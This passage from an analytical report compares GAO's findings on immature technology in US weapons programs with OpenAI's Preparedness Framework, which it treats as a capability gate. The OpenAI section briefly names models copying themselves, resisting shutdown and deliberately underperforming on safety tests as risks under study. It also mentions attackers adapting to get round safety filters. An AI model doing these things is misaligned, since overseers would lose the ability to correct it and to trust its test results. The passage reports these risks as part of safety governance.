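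| Entered with immature technology, 2018 to 2025 | 18 of 40 (45 percent) |
| On the pathway now, with technology still immature | 7 of 8 |
| Began without identifying any critical technologies, since 2018 | 11 |
| Entered with several immature technologies and made limited progress on them, since 2018 | 9 |
| Entered for rapid fielding and moved fully into production, since 2018 | 1 of 4 |

"Immature" here means below GAO's benchmark, which is TRL 7, or TRL 6 for satellites. Some of the 18 programs may therefore have met the Milestone B standard as usually read. But most of them probably did not, because GAO found that the programs it reviewed generally start with critical technologies at about TRL 5 or lower. Some started at TRL 3 or 4, when the technology is still in the laboratory.

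The figure of seven out of eight covers only some of the 23 current programs, apparently those whose progress GAO charted. The chart leaves out two programs that had only one critical technology. It represents each of the others by its least mature technology, so a program with one immature technology counts the same as a program with ten.

The 11 programs that identified no critical technologies are arguably a worse sign than the 18 that entered with immature technology (below TRL 7), because nobody had a list of technologies to rate. If these 11 are among the 40, and GAO did not count them as immature, then only 29 programs had ratings at the start, and 18 of those 29 (62 percent) entered with immature technology.

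GAO's count also excludes many programs: classified programs, programs with a lot of sensitive information, and the Missile Defense Agency's systems, which have no long-term cost and schedule baselines to measure against. Most of the programs it covers are large, and smaller ones may do better. In *Best Practice Alignment and Program Outcomes in DoD Middle Tier Acquisition*, Meadows and Teeple (2026) excluded 45 successful rapid prototyping programs because their files contained too little information, and all 45 were smaller than a major system.

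The programs rated their own technologies, and who does the rating can matter a great deal. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* describes a disagreement over an Army missile meant to replace the Stinger. The program office assessed the critical technologies itself and found some of them less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials couldn't say for certain why, but suggested that the contractors might have interpreted the levels more loosely. The Space Development Agency, which is building several groups of military satellites on the pathway, doesn't do formal technology risk assessments, but told GAO that its contractors make informal ones.

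### Five programs

The F-15EX fighter is GAO's example of the pathway working well. It entered rapid fielding with all its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. It is presumably the one rapid fielding program out of four that has moved fully into production. However, the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, so it was always likely to go more smoothly than a new kind of missile. Its success shows that the pathway can be fast when little remains to be invented, but not how much time a harder program would save by waiting for TRL 7.

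The Army put the XM30, an armored vehicle to replace the Bradley, on the pathway in 2018 but did not identify its 16 critical technologies until seven years later, in the year before GAO's 2026 assessment. Two of them, a high-voltage battery and a combined starter motor and generator, were immature (below TRL 7). By then the program had completed its critical design review, so if either one fails in testing, engineers may have to change a design they had considered finished. The five-year limit has also been less strict than it sounds, because for programs that joined before December 30, 2019, the five years start when the government first commits money, which for the XM30 was 2021.

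The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile program entered the pathway with immature technology (below TRL 7) and has delayed its move to the next stage by at least a year. To protect its schedule, the program cut its planned flight tests from seven to five. It was also testing some parts before the design was complete, so a failed part could force a redesign. Officials told GAO that the schedule had effectively no margin left. The Air Force still plans to begin a rapid fielding effort in late 2026, before the prototyping effort has finished. The five-year limit was meant to keep out technology that needed more time, but in this program it has reduced the testing that would show whether the technology works.

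The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber used the pathway to build a virtual prototype, a computer model of the modified aircraft. It moved to the ordinary route in December 2023 and then postponed its entry into engineering development by nearly two years. Tests of the design had shown that air reached the engines unevenly, and engineers had to redesign the inlets. They solved the problem in June 2025, but a study of whether the Air Force could afford the program delayed it further. The Air Force now expects the first usable aircraft 14 years after the program joined the pathway.

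GAO cites this delay in its argument about immature technology, but the case only partly supports it. The engines are modified commercial models, and the problem came from fitting them to an old airframe. Rating the engine alone could easily have left the problem undetected. Officials also blamed a funding shortage and the time taken to choose an engine supplier.

The Air Force's new sensors for the F-22 fighter show how a program can use the pathway to put off a later gate. When its rapid prototyping effort ended, the program had too little flight-test data to qualify for a production decision on the ordinary route. The Air Force started a rapid fielding effort instead, which includes buying hardware for 30 sets of sensors while testing continues. The first flight with the hardware installed on an F-22 then slipped from March to May 2026. Officials acknowledged the risk that flight tests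 would show the hardware needed changes, but said the sensors were urgently needed.

### The case for building early

Supporters of the pathway argue that the ordinary route is too slow for the United States to keep up with its rivals. Major defense programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, an essay on the department's reforms, says that American companies often demonstrate convincing prototypes that never reach the troops, while adversaries mass-produce ships, aircraft and munitions. If a rival is fielding new weapons every few years, waiting for TRL 7 creates a military disadvantage that a technology assessment does not measure.

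Another argument is that engineers learn things from building a complete weapon that separate laboratory tests would not reveal. Conventional Prompt Strike gives this some support. It entered the pathway with immature technology (below TRL 7), and problems in its early flight tests led the Navy and the contractor to revise how they made the missile. The department extended the prototyping effort by a year. In April 2025 the missile achieved the effort's main objective, a full flight test using the launch method planned for ships.

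Building early is useful only if the buyer can learn from the result before the next large purchase. The Space Development Agency buys its satellites in successive batches, called tranches, so that each can improve on the last. But it will have little time to apply lessons from its first tranche of missile-tracking satellites, which it expects to demonstrate in operation in January 2027, less than six months before the second tranche begins to launch and 13 months after it awarded contracts for the third.

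The Army's augmented-reality headset is a more expensive example. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the program produced nearly 10,000 units of its first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. The Army could have learned that these versions were inadequate from far fewer headsets.

### Developing immature parts separately

GAO counters the argument for speed by arguing that immature parts often slow a program down. The successful companies it has studied put only mature technologies, at TRL 7 or the equivalent, into a new product and develop the rest separately for later versions. They aim first for a minimum viable product, a version with just enough capability to be useful. They review the case for each product at least every six months and hold back most of the money until they have validated the design. Representatives of 14 of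 the 23 middle-tier programs told GAO that they did not intend to develop a minimum viable product.

For the imaginary missile-warning system, this approach would mean fielding the warning sensor first while a separate project developed the laser. The Army did something similar with its Mid-Range Capability, a ground-based missile launcher that takes much of its design from existing Navy systems. The Army has deployed two batteries and used one of its launchers to sink a cargo ship in an exercise with Australia in July 2025. The program is still working on upgraded wireless communications, which it expects to remain immature (below TRL 7) when the current effort ends.

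Some weapons are difficult to divide in this way. Officials in the B-52 engine program told GAO that an incremental approach would not suit them because every flight-critical system must work fully from the start. A hypersonic cruise missile likewise can't enter service before its engine is ready. For such weapons, GAO's advice amounts to waiting for the essential technology, and how much the delay matters depends on how urgently the military needs the weapon.

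Separate development also needs an organization to pay for it and a program willing to adopt the result. GAO acknowledges that the department lacks a good mechanism for this, and that programs have largely used the pathway to develop technologies the department considers important. A rule against immature technology would prevent programs from using the pathway this way, and some technologies might stop progressing unless the department created another way to develop them.

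The evidence on outcomes is also limited. GAO's comparison of the F-15EX with the delayed programs relies on a few cases that differ in much more than their starting TRLs. Meadows and Teeple examined a wider set of rapid prototyping programs, using a language model to score their documents against six recommended practices. Programs with better outcomes generally had stronger documentation of technology maturity. But only six unsuccessful programs had enough documents to include, so Meadows and Teeple did not statistically compare them with the successful ones. The scores also measured what the programs wrote down, which may differ from what they did.

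GAO also treats programs that end without a usable weapon as evidence against the pathway, but its own advice praises companies that stop a failing project before making a major investment. One program canceled during GAO's review was a prototyping effort for an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile, which the Navy ended early without delivering a weapon. Such an ending can be a good result if the prototype revealed a serious problem cheaply, but it is harder to defend when the government has already bought thousands of units.

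### The 2025 strategy and GAO's recommendation

In July 2026, GAO recommended that the department set a rule for fast-route programs that combine several technologies. They would have to either start with only mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed. If it applies GAO's usual benchmark of TRL 7, the fast route will have a stricter entry requirement than Milestone B.

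The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, issued in November 2025 under the department's new name, sets out plans to make the middle tier faster still. The department plans to delegate approvals to the lowest level allowed and abolish the advisory boards that review middle-tier programs, except when a problem needs senior attention. A digital system will identify those problems from data on cost, schedule and performance. The strategy does not list technology maturity among these warning signs, although a low TRL could reveal a problem years before it affected the schedule. The department also wants fewer milestone and gate reviews on all its acquisition pathways, and plans to seek funds for bonuses that reward managers for taking appropriate risks.

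The same strategy gives readiness assessments a larger role. As GAO summarizes it, the department intends to use lists of critical technologies and technology maturation plans to guide and oversee middle-tier programs. Every program should also use a technology readiness assessment (TRA) to help manage its risks. This would address the problem of the 11 programs that started without a list. But it would not create a gate, because a manager could complete the assessment, record a laser at TRL 4 and continue the program.

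The strategy adds that, for rapid prototyping, these assessments could focus only on integration, meaning whether the parts work together. That would suit a program like the B-52's, whose main technical problem was fitting a modified commercial engine to an old aircraft. It would be risky for a program with an unproven laser, because assessors looking only at integration could assume that the laser itself works. The proposal is safe only if programs mature their technologies before they enter the pathway, as GAO recommends.

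In January 2026, the secretary of defense ordered the department's chief technology officer to reorganize its innovation offices so that new technology reaches the troops sooner. The reorganization could eventually provide the separate development route that GAO's recommendation depends on. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in July.

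## How often immature technology passes and what it costs

Most of the major defense programs that GAO reviewed in 2006 had entered engineering development with immature technology. GAO's *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2006) reports that 10 percent had started with every critical technology at TRL 7 or higher, and 23 percent with every one at TRL 6 or higher. The programs that started with immature technology later exceeded their cost estimates by much more than the others. It is hard to say how much of that difference the technology caused, because programs that accept unproven technology are often ambitious, rushed or optimistic in other ways too.

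### The 1999 study of 23 technologies

The earliest evidence comes from GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), the report that recommended TRLs to the Defense Department. GAO examined 23 technologies. Four came from the carmaker Ford and the satellite maker Hughes, two of six companies that GAO had picked for developing advanced products unusually quickly. The other 19 came from five weapon programs. GAO chose some programs that had run into problems and some that had not. GAO asked the managers of each technology to work out what its TRL had been when it was added to the product. Their answers ranged from TRL 2 to TRL 9.

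GAO could report final or well-advanced results for four products.

| Product | TRL of each technology at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | Engine 5, rotor 5, infrared sensor 3, helmet display 3, integrated avionics 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition, a tank-seeking weapon | Acoustic sensor 2, infrared seeker 3, warhead 3, inertial unit 3, data processors 3 | 88% | 62% |
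| Hughes HS-702 satellite | Solar cells 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | Adaptive cruise control 8, voice controls 8 | None | None |

Costs typically grew 30 percent in an 11-year development program, according to Defense Department figures from the time, so the two Army programs did far worse than usual. The submunition had to find tanks by their sound from a great distance, but the sensor for this existed only in paper studies when the program began. The Army didn't build a prototype until more than six years later.

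The comparison favors the companies in ways that have little to do with TRLs. GAO selected them for their success, and a car's cruise control is much simpler to develop than an attack helicopter. The companies' TRLs also date from the start of product development, whereas the department usually launched a weapon program several years before that point, often while laboratories were still developing the technology. Some of the gap in TRLs therefore comes from measuring the weapons earlier. Finally, the managers rated each product after they knew how it had turned out, and someone explaining a large overrun has a reason to remember the technology as less ready than it seemed at the time.

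A comparison within the Comanche program avoids some of these problems, because its technologies shared a budget, schedule and leadership. The engine and rotor, which started at TRL 5, had fewer problems and added little to the overrun. The infrared sensor and the avionics started at TRL 3, and about ten years later neither had passed TRL 5. The Army's changes to the program's funding and scope, which GAO blames for part of the overrun, can't easily explain why some technologies did much better than others. However, avionics may simply be harder to develop than rotors.

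GAO also judged some of the successes too early. In 1999, it reported that the Marines' new amphibious vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine had stayed within 15 percent of their development estimates. By 2006, the vehicle's cost per unit had risen 36 percent above its initial estimate, according to GAO, and the projected cost of the submarine program had grown from $62.1 billion to $80.4 billion in five years, after inflation. Neither increase shows that the technologies GAO had examined (only two for the submarine) were at fault, but a program can evidently mature its technology early and still become much more expensive.

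### GAO's yearly counts

GAO has assessed the department's costliest weapon programs every year since 2003. The 2006 assessment covered 52 programs and shows how many reached each major decision with all their critical technologies mature.

| Decision | Standard | Programs with all critical technologies mature |
|---|---|---|
| Start of development | TRL 6 | 23% |
| Start of development | TRL 7 | 10% |
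| Design review | TRL 7 | 43% |
| Start of production | TRL 7 | 67% |

The rows cover different sets of programs, since many programs had not yet reached the later decisions. Even so, a third of the programs that had reached production entered it with at least one critical technology below TRL 7. GAO added the TRL 6 figure because the department objected that its own policy required only a demonstration in a relevant environment.

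Combining these figures with those from other years would be misleading, because GAO's sample is not random and changes over time. GAO picks programs for their cost, their stage and the interest Congress takes in them. Its *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2005) covered 54 programs, and the 26 programs with complete cost and schedule data in 2006 were not the same 26 as the year before. GAO's method has changed too. Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012) noted in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters* that GAO was moving from quantitative toward qualitative analysis. The recent figure of 18 immature starts out of 40 applies to the rapid prototyping pathway, not to Milestone B.

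A separate GAO review from 2006 also found that most of the programs it covered had started development with immature technologies. Nearly 80 percent had not fully followed the process the department had adopted three years earlier for building a sound case before committing to development.

### The gap in cost growth

The 2006 edition also compared how far development costs had risen above each program's first full estimate.

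| Standard for a mature start | Programs that met it | Programs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| TRL 7 | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| TRL 6 | 18.8% | 34.6% |

GAO reported a similar gap in its 2007 edition. Costs grew by 2.6 percent for programs that began with mature technologies and 32.3 percent for the rest. At the 2006 averages for TRL 7, a program with a $10 billion development estimate would overrun by about $0.5 billion if it began with mature technologies and about $3.5 billion if it did not.

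The figures for TRL 6 are less encouraging for the Milestone B rule. Lowering the standard from TRL 7 to TRL 6 raises the average overrun from 4.8 to 18.8 percent. If the cost comparison covered the same programs as the count, and all of them were the same size, the 13 programs that met only the lower standard overran by about 30 percent: (23 × 18.8 − 10 × 4.8) / 13 = 29.6. That is nearly as bad as the overrun for programs that met neither standard. The programs were not all the same size, so this is only a rough estimate. But it suggests that meeting the legal requirement, as it is usually read, gave a program little protection from cost growth, and that most of the benefit came with TRL 7.

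There are two reasons to treat the 30-point gap with caution. The group with mature technology was very small, since 10 percent of 52 programs is about five, and one unusual program could have moved its average a long way. GAO also weighted the averages by cost, which gives the largest programs the most influence. For the cost per weapon, GAO published both weighted and simple averages. The weighted averages were under 1 percent and nearly 27 percent, a gap of about 26 points, while the simple averages were 2.8 and 19.8 percent, a gap of 17 points.

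A program's age also affects its measured cost growth. GAO found that development costs had risen by 28.3 percent across 29 programs that had finished development or reached production, and about 70 percent of that increase came after the design review. A program that hasn't reached its design review will therefore usually show less cost growth than it ends up with. If the few programs with mature technology were younger than the others, that alone would make their cost growth look low.

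An overrun of 35 percent was also close to normal. GAO reported in its 2008 edition that development costs had grown 40 percent across the department's 95 major programs, up from 27 percent for the 75 programs of fiscal year 2000. Programs typically had immature technology (below TRL 7), and only a handful stayed near their estimates. Mature technology may be only part of what made that handful unusual, so it may not explain the whole gap.

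### Overruns and total cost

All of these figures compare a program with its own first estimate, so they measure how wrong the estimate was rather than what the weapon cost.

Suppose two versions of the imaginary missile-warning program each spend $13 billion on development. The first starts with its laser at TRL 4 and an estimate of $10 billion, so it overruns by 30 percent. The second spends $2 billion maturing the laser to TRL 7, then correctly estimates the remaining work at $11 billion and has no overrun. GAO's method would show a large advantage for the second program, although both cost taxpayers the same amount.

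The second program still had one advantage, which was that its managers learned what the laser would cost after spending $2 billion, when they could have dropped it, or the whole program, without losing much more. In the first program, the bad news came after the government had signed the main contracts. But treating the 30-point gap as money saved by waiting assumes that maturing a technology early costs less than maturing it late. That is plausible, for the reasons industry experts gave GAO in 1999, but comparisons of cost growth don't test it.

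### Spacecraft delays

The best-known attempt outside GAO to measure the effect concerns schedules. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007; journal version 2008) compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programs, grouped by their TRL at the start.

| TRL at the start | Average delay | Delay predicted by their model |
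|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

A program planned to take five years would therefore take almost nine on average if it started at TRL 4, and six if it started at TRL 6. The last column comes from an exponential model in which the delay, as a fraction of the planned duration, equals 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL). In this model, each additional level cuts the expected delay by about 43 percent.

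The curve fits the averages closely, with an R² of 0.94 (a perfect fit would be 1). But there are only five averages, each from about six programs, and individual programs varied much more. At every level, at least one program finished almost on time. Dubos and colleagues also fitted a curve to the worst delays, and it is about two and a half times as high as the curve for the averages. A manager starting at TRL 4 should expect a long delay on average, but can't tell from this model whether to plan for no delay or for triple the time.

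The overall trend is probably not due to chance. If TRLs had nothing to do with delays, the five averages would fall in this descending order only about once in 120 tries. But the study can't rule out other causes. Dubos and colleagues mention complexity and changing requirements as likely sources of delay, but their model includes only the TRL, so the delay in a program that was both complex and immature would be attributed entirely to immaturity.

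The TRLs in the study also differ from those that a gate uses. Dubos and colleagues averaged the ratings of each program's components, weighted by cost, and rounded down, so a program with an average of 4.62 counts as TRL 4. A program that counts as TRL 6 could contain a component at TRL 4, which would fail the Milestone B standard. The results support the idea that less mature programs run later, but they don't show what happens to a program when its least mature technology passes a particular level.

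With that reservation, delays shrink mostly between TRL 5 and TRL 6, and hardly at all between TRL 6 and TRL 7. In GAO's cost figures for weapons, the big improvement seems to come at TRL 7. This difference would make sense if ground tests can reproduce most of the stresses of space but fewer of those of combat, and it gives some support to GAO's practice of accepting TRL 6 for satellites. With about six programs at each level, the difference could also be due to chance.

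### Defense programs measured between milestones

Katz and several colleagues applied a similar method to weapons programs. They took their data from GAO's reports but measured how each program changed between fixed milestones, such as program start and design review. This reduces the problem of comparing young programs with old ones.

In the 2012 presentation, Katz and colleagues started with 128 systems and excluded ships and programs with too little data, which left 54. They picked 32 of these at random, eight each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and joint programs. Programs that started with less mature technology had longer delays and higher unit costs. Exponential curves fitted both patterns with R² values of about 0.99 up to the design review. As with the spacecraft, they grouped the programs by maturity before fitting the curves, so those values are weak evidence of how well anyone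 could predict the result of a single program.

A later study did not confirm the cost finding. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) concluded that following GAO's advice on technology maturity was associated with smaller changes in schedule but not in cost. Following its advice on design maturity was associated with smaller changes in both. Design maturity here means the share of engineering drawings ready for release, and GAO looks for at least 90 percent at the critical design review.

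Katz's dissertation, also titled *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, reports a lack of evidence that meeting the Defense Department's own, lower maturity standard affected either cost or schedule. This agrees with the rough calculation from GAO's 2006 figures, in which programs that met TRL 6 but not TRL 7 did little better than the rest. The two results are not independent, since both rely on GAO's data.

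A failure to find an effect on cost doesn't prove there is none, because costs vary so much between programs that a sample of this kind could easily miss a moderate effect. Immature technology could also raise costs by delaying the design. Engineers can't finish drawings for a radio bay until they know the size of the radio, so a late radio delays the design and makes it more expensive. An analysis that included both technology maturity and design maturity could then attribute to the design a cost increase that began with the technology.

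An unfinished design recently caused trouble for the Navy's Constellation-class frigate. According to GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), the Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to build six ships before completing the basic and functional design. In November 2025, the Navy ended work on four of them.

### Other explanations for the gap

GAO's averages do not adjust for how ambitious each program was. Ambitious programs tend to need new technology, but they also tend to be large, complicated and hard to integrate. Future Combat Systems had all of these features. A fair test would compare equally ambitious programs, some of which waited for their technology to mature and some of which did not. A randomized experiment is unlikely, because no military service would let a researcher choose at random which of its weapons to delay.

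Optimism is a second common cause. GAO describes a budget process that rewards programs for starting quickly, since officials who don't commit their money soon may lose it to another program. Early reviews then go ahead with incomplete knowledge and overly optimistic assumptions. An official who needs approval this year has the same reason to accept a laser at TRL 4 as to accept a low cost estimate. If both come from the same pressure, forcing the program to wait for TRL 7 would fix only the immature technology. NASA's Webb telescope might be an example, since it met its technology standard but had an unworkable budget.

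If some programs exaggerate their TRLs, the published gap in overruns is smaller than the true one, because GAO's group of mature programs includes a few that were not mature, and their overruns raise that group's average. In the 1999 study, hindsight probably widened the gap by lowering the ratings of technologies that had already caused trouble.

It is hard to say how common such errors are, but *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) describes unreliable ratings at the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. The agency tracks TRLs for individual parts, and a typical weapon has 30 to 50 major components. Its contractors had rated the parts inconsistently, and analysts had to fill gaps in the records before they could use them to forecast schedules. The agency has since introduced a standard TRL calculator.

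Immature technology can still do harm, and in some programs investigators have traced the damage to particular parts. The Air Force planned to buy five missile-warning satellites, known as the Space Based Infrared System High, for about $816 million each. Technology and design components matured late, which GAO says contributed to four breaches of the legal limits on unit cost. By 2006, the Air Force planned to buy three satellites at about $3.4 billion each. Buying fewer satellites raises the price of each one, so the fourfold increase overstates the effect of the technology, but cases like this make it hard to believe that immature technology has no effect on cost.

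The evidence is stronger for delays than for costs. In two sets of programs, from NASA and the Defense Department, those with less mature technology had longer delays. Immature technology alone probably doesn't explain all of the 30-point cost gap that GAO found, and the one study that measured programs between fixed milestones ultimately found no effect on costs.

### The Ford-class aircraft carrier

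The Gerald R. Ford-class aircraft carrier shows how a late part delays everything around it, which averages can't show. Katz's samples left out ships. In 2006, GAO listed the class, under its early name CVN-21, among 16 programs that had begun development with immature technologies (below TRL 7) and had not yet held a critical design review.

Three of the ship's new systems handle aircraft and weapons. Electromagnetic catapults launch the aircraft, where older carriers use steam. The arresting gear stops them on landing with water turbines and an electric motor instead of hydraulics. Eleven elevators, driven by electromagnetic motors instead of cables, bring bombs and missiles up from the magazines. A carrier needs all three systems to fight, so the ship isn't ready until the last of them works.

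The Navy wanted the new systems because it expected the new class to fly about a third more missions a day than the older Nimitz class, with several hundred fewer sailors, and to save about $4 billion per ship over a 50-year life. It originally planned to introduce them gradually over three ships. In 2002, the Pentagon's leaders decided to put them all on the first ship, which would deliver the benefits sooner. The Navy also had a reason not to wait, because it was about to retire its oldest carrier, the Enterprise, and the law requires it to keep 11 carriers in service.

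The Navy signed the main construction contract in 2008, while engineers were still developing and testing the new equipment on land. When those tests exposed a fault in the arresting gear's water turbines, engineers had to redesign them for a ship that was already under construction. Such problems are especially disruptive on a ship because the builder installs large equipment early and closes the hull around it, so a part that arrives late or changes shape can force workers to reopen finished spaces.

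The shipyard delivered the Ford in May 2017, about 20 months late and with none of its 11 weapons elevators working. Its cost had grown from about $10.5 billion to about $13 billion. The Navy accepted the last elevator in December 2021, and the ship left on its first deployment in October 2022, more than five years after delivery.

New technology explains only part of this. The first ship of any class tends to run late, and the Ford also had trouble with its propulsion system, a more conventional problem. According to GAO, eight of the Navy's major shipbuilding programs expected as of February 2026 to deliver ships later than their contracts required, and five of those had at least one ship running at least 42 months late. The elevators are the clearest evidence that new technology was at fault, because the Navy already had the ship and waited more than four years for them.

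Admiral Michael Gilday, then the head of the Navy, acknowledged in 2021 that putting 23 new technologies on one ship had raised the risk from the start. He wanted future ships to introduce only one or two at a time, after testing on land, which is close to the Navy's original plan for the class.

The second ship, the John F. Kennedy, has the same three systems. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the Navy moved the Kennedy's delivery from July 2025 to March 2027 to allow time to certify the arresting gear and continue work on the elevators. On that schedule, the Navy would receive the Kennedy more than 18 years after it signed the construction contract for the first ship.

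## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: capability thresholds as gates

The gates for weapons and spacecraft hold back technology that nobody has shown to work. Some developers of advanced AI have adopted gates for the opposite problem, a model that may be too good at something dangerous. They describe these gates in frontier AI safety frameworks, which are published policies for testing their most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In September 2026, it released the first model it had placed at the framework's highest level, because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

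### How a capability threshold reverses the logic of a TRL

A typical capability threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If a model reaches it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

Unlike a high TRL, which opens a gate, a high capability rating therefore closes one. The difference matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody has tested the imaginary missile-warning laser outside a laboratory, it stays at TRL 4, below the usual standard for Milestone B. But if nobody has tested whether an AI model can break into a power company's computers, there is no evidence that it has reached a threshold, so the developer can release it, unless the developer chooses to treat an uncertain result as a dangerous one.

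Proving that an ability is absent is also harder than proving that it is present. One successful flight test can show that a sensor detects missiles, but a model that fails a hacking test might still succeed with better instructions or extra software.

Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to find out whether its safeguards work, which is much closer to what a TRL measures. Suppose a developer builds a filter to block requests for help with weapons. Engineers might first try it on a fixed list of harmful requests, which resembles a laboratory test. They might then hire skilled attackers who change tactics whenever the filter blocks them, which is closer to a test in a relevant environment. The comparison is limited because attackers keep looking for ways around a filter after its release. A safeguard can therefore become less ready without anyone changing it, which doesn't normally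 happen to a laser that has worked in flight.

The table shows what each kind of mistake costs.

| What the assessor rates | Rating too low | Rating too high | Rating that helps the project proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology's readiness | Unnecessary testing and delay | Engineers design a system around something that doesn't work yet | High |
| A model's dangerous ability | The model goes out without safeguards it needs | Unnecessary safeguards, delay and refusals of harmless requests | Low |
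| The safeguards' readiness | Unnecessary work and delay | A dangerous model goes out with protection that fails | High |

An assessor who wants the project to proceed would tend to underrate the model's capabilities and overrate its safeguards. Either error could harm people who have no connection with the developer, while an inflated TRL mostly wastes the buyer's money and time. A high capability rating has some appeal as publicity for a powerful model, but it also brings delay and expense, so the pressure is probably mostly toward a low one.

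*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) defines ten levels, from 0 to 9, that take an AI system from first principles to deployment. Reviewers decide at each level whether the team can move on, and a team that finds a problem can return to an earlier level. The scale keeps the original logic of TRLs. It could help a hospital decide whether a diagnostic model is reliable enough to use, but a general-purpose model could reach the top level and still be dangerous if misused.

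### Risk categories and levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, 2025. OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no third version appears to be public. The framework covers risks of "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories.

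| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
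| AI self-improvement | The model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months |

OpenAI tracks a capability, with High and Critical levels, only if it could plausibly cause severe harm and OpenAI can measure it. The harm must also be impossible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI studies several other abilities as "research categories" without setting levels for them, including helping to make nuclear weapons, copying itself and resisting shutdown, and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. An ability left off the tracked list can't close the gate, just as a technology can't if it is missing from a weapon program's list of critical technologies.

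Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company must also protect the model from theft while developing it. If the model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, before using it on a large scale internally. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is stronger security.

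At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version gave examples of safeguards for High but left the Critical standard for later. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

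The gate at High comes much later in a project than Milestone B does. A weapon program reaches Milestone B before it spends most of its money, but OpenAI decides whether to release a model after paying to train it. Refusing release at that point is expensive, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. The Critical rule applies earlier, but testers still need a partly trained model to measure its capabilities.

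### Reports, advice and the final decision

Before releasing a model that might reach a new threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best available software around it, to approximate what a determined attacker could achieve. Even so, OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

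Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has reached a threshold, or it can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. It relies on overall judgment, so no test score automatically determines its decision.

A Safeguards Report then lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection performed, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the second version clearer than the first but a weak commitment, because it sets no level of assurance for safeguards. "Sufficiently minimize" is indeed vaguer than the old condition for Milestone B, since an outsider can check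 whether anyone has demonstrated a laser in a relevant environment but not whether a risk is sufficiently small.

The advisory group can't block a release. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board of directors oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI builds the model, writes the standard, chooses the tests, rates the results and decides on release, whereas in US defense programs the contractor that builds a weapon doesn't decide whether it passes Milestone B.

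It is not entirely clear who does the daily work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Under the framework, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements in a category if another developer releases a model at High or Critical in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

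The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if an attacker can use an equally capable model without them. The condition that OpenAI keep stricter safeguards than the other developer should prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, if both follow it. But OpenAI's minimum would then depend on the least careful company with a comparable model. The Milestone B rule never had such a clause, although an official could waive the technology condition for critical national security objectives, which might include keeping up with a rival country.

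### Biology: treating a model as High without proof

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching High in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software on a user's behalf, and treated it as High. OpenAI described this as a precaution in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

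OpenAI applied the safeguards because it could not rule out the ability, whereas missing evidence usually lets development proceed. A developer that waited for proof would have had to find out whether novices could actually make a weapon with the model's help, and no safe experiment can test that directly.

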